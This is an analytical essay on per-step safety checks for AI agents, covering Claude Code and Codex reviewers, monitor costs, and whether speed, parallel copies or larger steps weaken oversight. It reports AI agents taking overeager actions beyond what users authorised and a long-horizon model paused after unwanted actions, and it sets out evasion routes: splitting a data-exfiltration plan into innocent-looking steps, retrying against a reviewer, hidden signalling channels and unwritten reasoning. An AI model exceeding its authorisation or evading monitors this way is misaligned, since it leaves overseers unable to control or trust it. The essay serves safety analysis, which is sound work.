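# Per-Step Checks on AI Reasoning: Whether Speed or Task-Splitting Defeats Them

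## What a per-step check is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. A per-step check is a test that accepts or rejects each step of that work. Companies already use such checks on agents that write software. Some designs for far more capable systems rely entirely on them for safety, checking every piece of reasoning or every goal the system sets. Proponents hold that these checks keep the system safe however fast it runs. The main objection is that a harmful plan may consist of steps that each pass.

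### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so an agent needs a second program to carry out actions such as opening a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final message. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

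Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. Codex stores this as a separate entry, alongside the tool call and the result. The entry holds a readable summary and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decode, so a check running on the user's own computer can read only the summary.

A step is one unit of an agent's work that a check can examine. It may be a piece of written reasoning, an action such as a tool call, or a subgoal, which is an intermediate aim. Subgoals can be written down where a check could read them. Codex, for example, has a tool for updating a written task plan. Whoever builds the check decides where one step ends and the next begins. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the fullest public account of such a check. If Claude Code, the company's coding agent, joins several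 shell commands into one line, the check treats the whole line as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script does, not just the command that starts it.

The trace is the full ordered record of steps in one piece of work. The model's prompt is usually close to the trace, but the two can differ. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened. A check that depends on the full history therefore needs a copy stored somewhere else.

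### An office agent and a payroll file

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the firm's payroll file, because employees ask when their pay will arrive and managers ask for totals. It is also allowed to email people inside and outside the firm, but it must not send payroll data outside the firm.

A typical trace might contain a line of reasoning about a manager's question, a tool call that opens the payroll file, the file's contents, a second line of reasoning and an email with the answer. This is fine if the manager works at the firm, because the prohibition concerns where the data ends up. The firm cannot enforce the prohibition by withdrawing one of the permissions without losing work it wants done.

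### What the check reads

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three components: a view, which sets the part of the trace the monitor reads; a cadence, which sets when it runs; and a scoring function, which returns a suspicion score. A working system also needs some response to a bad score.

The narrowest kind of check, a memoryless one, sees only the current step. When the office agent sends its email, a memoryless check receives the address and the text of the message. It may well catch a column of names and salaries, but it can't tell that a single unlabelled figure came out of the payroll file four steps earlier. A sequence monitor judges each step in light of the trace so far, which includes the opening of the file. Pramod and colleagues test both kinds. Their baseline monitor reads only the agent's current message, while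 their sequential monitors read everything up to that point.

Many designs fall in between. The automated check in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because a persuasive rationalisation ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could sway the verdict. It also removes the tool results because hostile instructions tend to enter there, hidden in a web page or a file. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. In the payroll case, such a check would have the wording of the email and a record that the agent opened the file, but not the salaries to compare the wording with.

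When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results back into what the check sees, the check performed worse on a test set of overeager actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Showing the check only the tool calls produced the fewest misses of any variant, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The other large choice is whether to check reasoning or actions. A check on actions examines what the agent is about to do, and a check on reasoning examines the chain of thought that leads up to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In the office agent's case, the unlabelled figure in the email reveals little, but a line of reasoning such as "the recruiter wants the director's salary, so the figure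 goes in the message" would reveal the plan before the email exists, provided the model writes that line down. Anthropic regards the two kinds of check as complementary. A check on actions can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning, and a check on reasoning can reveal the intent behind an action that looks harmless.

### When it runs

A blocking check must finish before the next step can begin. An after-the-fact check runs while the agent continues, or after it has finished.

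Claude Code's check is blocking, and so is Codex's Auto-review feature, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. To do anything else, it has to request approval. Under Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies each request, and Codex can't take the action until it is approved.

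OpenAI reviewed its own staff's interactions with coding agents within 30 minutes of their completion, IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026, and had covered tens of millions of them in five months. The outlet added that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. A check of that kind could stop the office agent's email from being sent, whereas a later review would only tell someone about it roughly half an hour afterward. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about stolen data, which nobody can take back. They therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it carries out the overall goal.

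Blocking slows every step, so deployed systems save time by leaving most steps unchecked. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer examined only the other 720. Claude Code likewise allows file reads, searches and edits within the project folder without calling the model that does the checking. "Per-step" is therefore a somewhat generous label for these products, which check only the steps their designers consider risky. An office agent built the same way would probably open the payroll file without a check, and the first check would come at the email. Evidence from these products therefore applies only partly to the safety proposals that promise a check on every step.

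### Who scores the step, and how

In the oldest arrangement, a person approves each step. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these requests, and there were so many that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. At OpenAI, some staff grew tired of approving actions and set up standing permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

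Both companies responded by handing the approvals to a model. Codex sessions in Auto-review mode stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Claude Code's version is now the default on most of its subscriptions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a longer-term case for automation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy. They argue that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities outgrow the supervisor's, especially at machine scale and speed, so they plan to use AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

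An automated checker can apply fixed rules, a model's judgement, or both in sequence. Anthropic's Claude Code first applies the user's explicit "deny" and "ask" rules. Actions left for the model to judge go through up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no with a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. The model checks an action again only if the filter flags it, and this time it writes out its reasoning before deciding.

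A monitor's performance is measured by its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% for the fast filter and 0.4% for the two stages together. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter flagged, so recall on 52 real overeager actions fell from about 93% for the filter alone to 83% for the full system. That sample is small, and the 83% could easily be off by several points in either direction. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the full system's recall was about 94%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistaken a loosely worded request from the user for permission to do something much bigger.

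Some systems return a graded score and let the operator set the threshold. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues test rate suspicion from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs, and the operator bases the threshold on how many false alarms people have time to review. Systems also commonly use several layers of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model instead of its text), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

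### What happens when a step fails

The bluntest response is to end the session, which Anthropic's Claude Code does only as a last resort. When its check denies an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path in good faith, so a mistaken denial leads to one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and calls in the user, or shuts down if no user is present. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests. The agent found another way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped and asked in the other 3.

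Returning a reason for a denial also lets the agent try again with some information about what the reviewer will allow. Trębacz and colleagues watch for agents that try to game the reviewer, and Auto-review also halts the work after repeated denials. Counting denials requires a small amount of memory, though the system otherwise judges each request separately.

### The two questions

Suppose that a trace consists of steps 1 to *n*, and that a check returns "pass" or "fail" for each.

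If a system takes less time on each step, but the model, task, check and boundaries between steps stay the same, does any step that used to fail now pass, or the reverse? This question leaves aside whether a faster system gets more done in a day, including more harm. Proponents of per-step checks answer that the verdicts stay the same, which is at least a natural view for a check that reads text and doesn't take time into account.

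If every step in a trace passes the check, is the whole trace harmless? A check with a recall of 83% will pass some steps that it should stop, though better engineering may reduce their number. The question is harder if we assume the check is perfectly accurate, so that every step it passes is permissible by the standard it applies to single steps. Suppose the office agent is allowed to read the payroll file and to send email. If a flawless check confirms that both steps in a given trace are permissible, has it also confirmed that the payroll data stayed inside the firm?

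A check that gives the same verdicts at any speed can still pass every part of a harmful task, so answering the speed question would not settle whether task-splitting defeats the check. OpenAI ran into this problem during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access after the model took unwanted actions, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that checking single actions is no longer enough to track what a long run of them is for. OpenAI now wants its safeguards to check whether each action is allowed and also to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" This is one company's experience with one model and gives no rate for such sequences, but it shows that the problem has come up in practice.

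## Running the same steps on a faster clock

Computers may come to think far faster than the people who supervise them. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, says that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Switching speed is different from thinking speed, but an AI that thought ten million times faster than a person would do nearly four months of thinking in a second. Nobody could approve its steps one at a time. Supporters of per-step checks answer that no person has to, as long as something reliable examines each step before it takes effect.

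### Kaplan's network of agents

Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher at iQ Company, makes the claim most plainly in *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024). He proposes building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at any cognitive task, as a network of many AI agents and people working together instead of a single enormous model. Each agent can be a black box whose inner workings nobody can read, but the network uses a shared set of explicit symbols and rules, so people can inspect and audit what passes between the agents. Kaplan compares this to the way a society makes laws about people's actions without trying to police their thoughts.

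Near the end, the white paper states that the design stays safe "regardless of how quickly the speed of thinking in the system occurs", even once people can no longer keep up, but it gives no argument for this. For the details, Kaplan refers readers to more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and design disclosures. iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten patent applications, and the company's *Research* page adds a later conference paper, *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence* (2025).

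On the business podcast Smart Business Revolution, Kaplan describes an agent that sets a goal in full view of the network. The system can then check whether the goal is ethical and catch a bad one before the agent acts on it. The step being checked is therefore the subgoal, and the check is a blocking one. In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague, Kaplan adds that the network can record every action and message for later audit. If the agents come to think thousands of times faster than people, some agents can watch the others. Kaplan also mentions technical ways to make the system pass through checks as it thinks, but doesn't describe them.

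People have a large part in this design at first, voting on the system's ethics and training personal agents that carry their values. But Kaplan expects them to keep up for only the next few years, after which the agents do the checking. In the white paper, Kaplan criticizes Constitutional AI, a method in which one AI polices another using a written list of principles, for making AI responsible for AI safety. At high speed, Kaplan's own network would do the same. Its agents would at least draw their values from millions of people, whereas a constitution may come from a few developers, but Kaplan concedes that the design can't guarantee those values will stay the same as the system evolves.

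### Checking the text between model calls

The forum post *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!* applies a similar idea to the plain text that large language models (LLMs) produce. Its writer calls it a "butterfly idea" and admits to understanding only vaguely how these models work inside, but the post explains better than Kaplan does why the order of events matters.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to work through a long problem it has to read back what it has already written. In the post's proposal, a second, simpler model acts as a verifier. It reads each output before anything else does, including the model that wrote it, and looks for text that seems to lead towards harmful behaviour. Output that passes goes on to the next call. If any output fails, the whole system stops at once.

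The post assumes that a single pass through the model is never superintelligent, so superintelligence can only emerge over many passes. It also assumes that the model carries only text from one pass to the next, and that any behaviour that emerges from a group of models working together shows up in the output of at least one of them. Under these assumptions, an AI would have to work out in writing how to trick the verifier or resist being switched off, and the verifier would see the start of the plan before the AI could build on it. The writer expects a verifier at the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to be good enough and to cost almost nothing compared with the model it checks. In the worst case, the verifier is as large as that model and the cost doubles.

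One commenter rejects all three assumptions. Even early language models predicted the next token far better than people could, so a single pass may already be very capable. Developers also give models memory in other ways, such as letting them retrieve stored documents or continuing to train them during use. An AI could also leave information in its surroundings and find it later. Against the third assumption, the commenter argues that well-understood parts often behave in poorly understood ways when combined. The writer replies that retrieval and tool use still pass through text the verifier can read. That covers retrieved documents, but not training that changes the model or reasoning the model never writes down, and it helps little with a note whose meaning only the AI knows.

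Another commenter imagines asking for a drug to cure a disease. The answer is a chemical formula a few tokens long, and an older, weaker model has to decide whether the drug will have deadly side effects years later. The writer replies that such an output would break the first assumption, since a single pass would have produced something superintelligent. The commenter agrees and says this is why the assumption is bad. The commenter seems right, because the danger here is that a short output can have consequences that are hard to predict from it, and the verifier has to predict them however many passes the AI took.

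None of these objections is about speed, however. They would apply just as well to an AI that wrote one word an hour.

### Why the verdicts stay the same

Both proposals depend on an argument about order, which compares two runs of the same AI on the same task, the second *k* times faster than the first. In each run, steps 1 to *n* are subject to a blocking check, with or without memory, whose verdicts do not depend on the time.

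Step 1 depends on the model and the prompt. Neither has changed, so the step is the same and the check returns the same verdict. Step 2 can't begin until that verdict arrives, so it starts from the same history as before and also comes out the same. The same reasoning applies to each later step through step *n*, so every step gets the same verdict as before.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even at the same speed. The argument then applies to probabilities, so every possible trace is as likely on the fast machine as on the slow one.

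The conclusion depends on the check having time to finish. Some software times out and lets the request through, and a check built that way would pass more steps as the AI sped up and the queue grew. The conclusion also depends on the agent finding the same information at either speed. If the office agent from the payroll example looks up this month's total, a slow agent may open the file after the payroll office has corrected it, and a fast one may open it before. The two traces would then differ, and the check's verdicts might too. A test at low speed is therefore only approximate evidence about high speed, though this effect doesn't favour either agent.

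A more basic limit is that the argument only compares two speeds. It shows that the fast system is as safe in each task as the slow one, so if the slow office agent could email the director's salary to a recruiter without failing a check, the fast one can too. Kaplan says the design *remains* safe, but the argument supports this only if the design was safe to begin with.

In Kaplan's design, the check also changes as the system speeds up. People help judge the goals while they can keep pace, and after that only agents do. The argument doesn't cover replacing one checker with another. The white paper also describes a system that keeps learning as it solves problems. If the checking agents learn too, their standards may drift. The drift per step needn't depend on speed, but at 1,000 times the speed, three years of changes happen in about 26 hours, which leaves people little time to notice them.

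### How the check limits the speed

A blocking check makes the AI wait for each verdict, so speeding up the AI doesn't affect the verdicts, but the waiting limits how fast the whole system can run. Suppose the AI takes 1 second to produce a step and the check takes 0.1 seconds, for a total of 1.1 seconds per step. If the AI becomes 100 times faster and the check stays the same, each step takes 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 seconds, so the whole system is only 10 times faster. Even if the AI took no time at all, the check would still take 0.1 seconds per step, so the whole system can never become more than 11 times faster.

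In general, if a step takes *s* seconds, a check takes *c* seconds and the AI becomes *k* times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole system = (*s* + *c*) / (*s*/*k* + *c*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1 + *s*/*c*. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole.

| Speed of the AI alone | Time per checked step | Speed-up of the whole system | Share of time spent waiting for the check | Further speed-up from removing the check |
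|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.1 s | 1× | 9% | 1.1× |
| 10× | 0.2 s | 5.5× | 50% | 2× |
| 100× | 0.11 s | 10× | 91% | 11× |
| 1,000× | 0.101 s | 10.9× | 99% | 101× |

A human checker limits the speedup much more. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each 1-second step, even making the AI infinitely fast would speed up the whole system by only about 3%. This is why most plans for very fast AI don't have a person approve each step.

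The worrying figures are in the last column of the table, which shows how much faster the system runs without the check. At the original speed, removing the check makes the system 10% faster, which is hardly worth the risk. With an AI 1,000 times faster, removing it makes the system about 100 times faster. So speed doesn't weaken the check directly, but it gives the operator more and more reason to weaken it.

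The safest response is to run the same check on faster hardware, because the verdicts then stay the same. An operator might instead replace the check with a smaller, faster model, but that is a different check with its own misses. Checking fewer steps also helps. If the 0.1-second check ran on only 7.2% of steps, the share that the reviewer examined in the Codex snapshot, the limit would rise from 11 times to about 140 times. But the argument that verdicts stay the same would then cover only the steps that someone had decided in advance to check.

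The operator could also let the AI work ahead while its checks are pending, but hold back every email, command and file change until the verdict arrives. This still protects against outside harm and removes much of the waiting. It works only while the AI can continue without an answer from outside. For example, an agent that has just requested a file can't do much until it has read the file.

### Errors per task and errors per day

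Real checks miss some harmful steps. Suppose that one step in 100,000 is harmful and the check catches 90% of harmful steps. Then one step in a million is harmful and gets through. If misses are independent, a task with 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of containing at least one such step. Running the task faster doesn't change that chance, because the steps are the same.

The number of misses per day does depend on speed. At one step a second, the first miss comes after a million seconds on average, or about 11.6 days. At 1,000 steps a second, it comes after about 17 minutes, and there are about 86 misses a day. Reaching that speed requires a fast check. A blocking check that takes 0.1 seconds provides a modest safety benefit by limiting a single agent to at most 10 steps a second, so the average time to the first miss is at least about 28 hours.

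Which of these counts matters depends on whether the amount of work is fixed. If it is, a faster agent finishes sooner and makes the same number of mistakes. But firms tend to give a faster agent more work, and the people who clean up after it don't get any faster. Suppose they take a week to find and undo the effects of each miss. At one step a second, there would be 0.6 unresolved misses on average at any time. At 1,000 steps a second, there would be about 605, and some might start to interact.

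False alarms grow in the same way. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the full check in Claude Code. Claude Code normally sends a denial back to the agent, but a similar system could send every alarm to a person. At one step a second, that system would produce about 346 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to review, four people could handle them. At 1,000 steps a second, there would be about 346,000 a day, and reviewing them would take 3,600 people.

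A firm would probably raise the check's alarm threshold rather than hire more reviewers. To get back to 346 false alarms a day, it would need a false-positive rate of four in a million. A higher threshold usually lets more harmful steps through, so misses *per task* would rise. The argument about unchanged verdicts assumes that the check stays the same, which is hard to maintain with a fixed budget for human review.

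Speed weakens after-the-fact checks most, because the AI continues to act until the report arrives. If the report takes 30 minutes, as OpenAI's reviews could, an agent that takes one step a second completes 1,800 further steps. One that takes 1,000 steps a second completes 1.8 million, and at one miss per million steps it will on average have taken nearly two more harmful steps before anyone learns of the first. To limit the faster agent to 1,800 further steps, the report would have to arrive within 1.8 seconds. An after-the-fact check can therefore be adequate for a slow system and close to useless for a fast one, even if it reads the same trace and reaches the same verdict.

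A faster agent can also make more attempts to get past the same check in a given time. Suppose a check stops 99.9% of attempts at some harmful action, and the attempts are independent. An agent that tries once a minute has about a 6% chance of succeeding within an hour. An agent 1,000 times faster makes 60,000 attempts in that hour and is almost certain to succeed. Real attempts aren't fully independent. An agent that repeats the same request may get the same answer every time, while one that learns from each denial may do better than these figures suggest.

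The defence here is to limit the total number of attempts. With a limit of twenty, the same as Claude Code's cap on total denials, the chance of success in this example is about 2%, whether the agent makes the attempts in twenty minutes or one second. A limit on denials *per hour* would also hold back a fast agent, but by slowing it down.

### A slow AI with a fast supervisor

A proposal that treats safety as a "finite game" speeds up the supervisor instead of the AI. The powerful AI is slowed down, perhaps to one substantial output a month. The supervisor would be weaker, about as capable as today's best models, but it would think so fast that it had months or years of subjective time between the AI's actions. It would control every channel between the AI and the world, and it could veto anything.

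According to the proposal, such a supervisor needn't be as intelligent as the AI, because the AI can only choose from a finite list. If the AI must output one of 50,000 symbols, the supervisor can examine all 50,000 and veto the dangerous ones. Intelligence helps the AI find the best item on the list quickly, but it doesn't add new items. The proposal extends this reasoning to the physical world, where there are only so many forces and kinds of engineering through which anyone could cause a catastrophe, so in principle a patient supervisor could list every route and guard it.

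A finite list can still be far too long to search. The proposal addresses this by releasing the AI's output in very small pieces. Suppose the AI spends a month delivering a 50-page mathematical proof, one bit (a 0 or a 1) every 1.3 seconds. The next 60 bits have 2^60 possible continuations, or about 10^18. A fast enough supervisor could examine them all before approving the next bit. If the AI released whole tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a search of similar size would reach only about four tokens ahead.

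Exhaustive search will not reveal where a 50-page document is heading, even if the supervisor checks bits instead of tokens or runs much faster. Choosing one token from 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so looking 60 bits ahead covers just under four tokens. Smaller steps give the supervisor more chances to reject a continuation, but they don't let it see any further into the text. Extra speed helps very little because each additional bit of lookahead doubles the work, so a supervisor 1,000 times faster gains only about 10 bits, which is less than one token. The 60-bit estimate also assumes that judging each continuation takes a single operation. A large language model can easily use 10^12 operations to read one token, and at that rate the search would reach only about 20 bits ahead.

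In a discussion of the proposal, a critic raised the related objection that the AI could divide a dangerous plan into harmless-looking pieces that extend well beyond 60 bits. The defence was that the supervisor remembers everything that came before and judges each piece in that context, and that fewer endings remain plausible as a message takes shape. In the example offered, the AI sends a military order in fragments, and the supervisor can guess the last word and take precautions before it arrives.

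This is a good reply, but it gives up most of the original argument. The protection now comes from the supervisor's memory and judgement, as in any sequence monitor, and no longer from listing every possibility. It also works only when the early pieces reveal how the output will end. If the office agent writes "The figure you asked for is", a supervisor can predict that a number will follow, but it can't tell whether that number will be the director's salary unless it has read the payroll file.

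The critic also pointed out that some disasters need only a tiny final action, such as flipping a switch, and that the supervisor may not recognise what the action does if its effect depends on a long, complicated chain of earlier outputs. The defence was that nothing takes effect without approval, and that an AI would need a long series of visible preparations to gain access to such a switch. Requiring approval removes the problem of reacting in time, but the supervisor still has to recognise the action or the preparations as dangerous. Running the supervisor faster helps with that only if more thinking would lead it to the right answer.

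The proposal has several acknowledged limits. If the AI and the supervisor think at similar speeds, a series of innocent-looking actions defeats the monitoring. The supervisor must be roughly trustworthy. The AI must have no hidden ways to send signals, such as patterns in its power use, so the hardware would need careful shielding. The design targets obvious catastrophes and won't catch subtler harms, such as gradual manipulation of what people want. It also applies only to systems built this way from the start, so it does nothing about a fast AI that someone else is already running.

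One of its conditions, which deserves wider use, is that the AI must be slow in absolute terms as well as much slower than the supervisor, because some defences take a fixed amount of time. A software fix may take minutes, new equipment days and an agreement between institutions weeks. If the AI acts once a month, people have about 30 days to respond. If both systems run a billion times faster, the supervisor can do as much thinking per action as before, but people have only a few thousandths of a second. The calculations about human reviewers and late reports support the same conclusion.

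The largest open question is whether extra time can make up for a weaker mind. A chimpanzee with unlimited time would probably never work out that people can destroy its habitat through economic policy, because it lacks the concepts. The proposal's defence is that today's AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are general reasoners, so a model with enough time could develop whatever concepts it needs, but this is a conjecture. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, stronger players did worse against weaker ones when slowed down, but the game has fixed rules that both players know. A more telling experiment would give a weaker model increasing amounts of time to uncover a stronger model's hidden strategies, and measure whether its success rate levels off below 100%.

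## Speed from parallel copies, larger steps and unwritten reasoning

The argument that speed doesn't change a check's verdicts applies when an AI produces the same steps in less time, as it would on faster chips. An operator can also save time by running many agents at once, letting each agent do more between checks, or using a model that writes down less of its reasoning, but all of these change what reaches the check.

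### Many agents at once

A blocking check that takes 0.1 seconds limits one agent to ten steps a second, but a thousand agents, each with its own copy of the check, can take 10,000 steps a second between them. Running copies in parallel is an easy way around the speed limit when the work divides into independent parts, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. The argument about unchanged verdicts still applies within each agent's trace.

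The assumption that every step gets checked no longer holds. The number of steps grows with the number of agents, and each check costs money. If the operator adds agents without adding checks, either the agents sit idle or some steps go unchecked, and a busy firm would probably choose to leave steps unchecked.

The assumption of a single trace can also fail. Suppose ten copies of the office agent share a drafts folder. One copies a salary from the payroll file into a draft, and another sends the draft. A sequence monitor would see both steps if one agent took them, but if each copy had its own monitor, no single monitor would see both.

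The number of agents the world could run is rising quickly. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026) that the AI chips sold so far could do 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold up to a year earlier, with only 2.6 times the raw computing power. Li and Bye (2026) projected in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. If 100 million agents each took a step every ten seconds, checking all of them would require 10 million verdicts a second.

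In some places use is growing faster than capacity. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured use by the company's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. A year at that pace would be a 4,096-fold increase, so it can't last long. But after even three months, a check with fixed capacity that once covered all the traffic would cover only an eighth of it.

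More chips can run more checks as well as more agents, and a check run by a language model probably benefits from the same efficiency gains as the agents. Human reviewers don't get faster in this way, so a growing number of agents would overwhelm them with alarms, just as a faster agent would.

OpenAI has chosen to monitor nearly everything its own agents do. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, put coverage of internal coding-agent traffic at more than 99.9% in March, which could still leave up to 10,000 of every ten million interactions unmonitored. By late October, OpenAI was also monitoring all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (in which a model practises tasks for reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That commitment doesn't extend to weaker models, although the largest projected fleets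 consist of cheaper ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar monitoring of all customer use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. In OpenAI's internal use, the monitors alert people who can stop the work. These checks happen after the fact, so reports on fast agents can still arrive late despite the broad coverage.

Outsiders mostly have to take such coverage on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how well companies oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and verify its numbers.

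### What the checks cost

Checks run on the same chips as the agents, and those chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Under those conditions, every check takes chip time away from work that somebody would pay for.

Anthropic has published figures on this overhead for its constitutional classifiers, which are language models that screen conversations for forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

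An overhead of 23.7% means that checks use 19% of the total computing power. This share is the same for one agent as for a large fleet, but a data center that could run 100 million agents without checks would run about 19 million fewer with them, which gives its operator a strong incentive to find a method that uses less computing power.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens everything cheaply and reserves the expensive review for suspicious cases. The two-stage check in Claude Code works on the same principle. If the screen costs *c*₁ per exchange, the full review costs *c*₂ and the screen passes on a share *p* of exchanges, then:

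average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Suppose the screen adds 0.5% to the compute needed to run the model, the full review adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges go on to review. The average overhead is then 0.5% + (2% × 25%) = 1%. Anthropic's researchers cut compute 40-fold compared with running their baseline classifier on every exchange, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

Of the screens they tested, a linear probe needs the least computation. It takes numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up, which requires almost no extra computation. The researchers built one on Claude Sonnet 4, using numbers from all of its layers, and trained it to imitate the graded scores of a much larger classifier. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot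 use, and compared how often attacks succeeded. The probe stopped attacks nearly as well as separate classifier models, and a combination of the two needed less computation and was harder to fool.

A low-compute screen also limits what the whole system can catch, because the higher-compute reviewer sees only the cases the screen flags. If the screen catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90% overall, however much the operator spends on the second stage.

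False refusals probably matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's task has many steps, and a mistaken denial at any of them interrupts the work. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.38% per step would interrupt about 32% of harmless 100-step tasks at least once. A rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 5%. Anthropic measured these rates on conversations, so the rates for checks on actions may be higher or lower. Still, the cost of checking every step seems to be falling fast enough that cost alone is a weak reason to leave steps unchecked.

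### Fewer, larger steps

An operator can also save time by checking less often, so that more happens between checks. This moves the boundaries between steps, but the speed argument assumes they stay the same.

Suppose an agent needs 0.01 seconds for each action and the check needs 0.1 seconds for each verdict, whatever the size of the step. A task of 1,000 actions then takes:

| Actions per checked step | Number of checks | Total time |
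|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 110 s |
| 10 | 100 | 20 s |
| 100 | 10 | 11 s |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.1 s |

Grouping actions into steps of ten makes the system 5.5 times faster, but it would save only about 8% of the time if the agent needed a full second per action. An operator therefore gains more from larger steps when the agent is faster.

Larger steps can sometimes improve safety. If the office agent writes one script that opens the payroll file, picks out a salary and emails it to a recruiter, a memoryless check that reads the whole script covers everything relevant before any of it runs. If the agent instead opened the file in one step and sent the email in another, the check would see only one of them at a time.

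A check often has to predict what a step will do instead of reading it, because a script may take the recipient's address from a file that the check hasn't read, or do different things depending on what it finds. The problem is worse when the step is a subgoal. "Answer this week's payroll questions" is an acceptable aim, but it reveals very little about the next 200 actions. Kaplan's design, which checks goals before agents act on them, therefore depends heavily on how finely the agents divide their goals.

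A single instruction can lead to many hours of work. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, in a closed laboratory setting and with up to 64 subagents. Experts watched for safety but were not allowed to steer the research. The first success came after 29 hours. The experts then asked for a version that worked on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Checking only the goals people set would have meant reviewing two goals in 41 hours of work. Checking each tool call would have meant reviewing far more, so the length of a run matters less than where the designer puts the boundaries between steps.

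More capable models may also need less text to do the same work. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how programs function without seeing their source code. OpenAI found that Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens. Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean fewer actions, but they give a check that reads the text less evidence for each problem solved.

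### Why hard problems end up in writing

A model that writes less may also be doing more of its reasoning internally. Its design determines whether it can do this for hard problems.

A typical language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so a model with *L* layers can do roughly *L* dependent calculations in a row in one pass. To bring a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it on the next pass. A simple sum may fit into one pass, but for a problem that needs thousands of calculations in sequence, the model has to write out intermediate results unless it has learned a shortcut.

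Korbak, Balesni and colleagues set out the safety case for checking written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). If a harmful plan is too hard to work out in one pass, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a check can read it. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do internally, but training could change that tendency. The paper asked developers to measure and report how well monitors can read their models' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out when that question came up about OpenAI.

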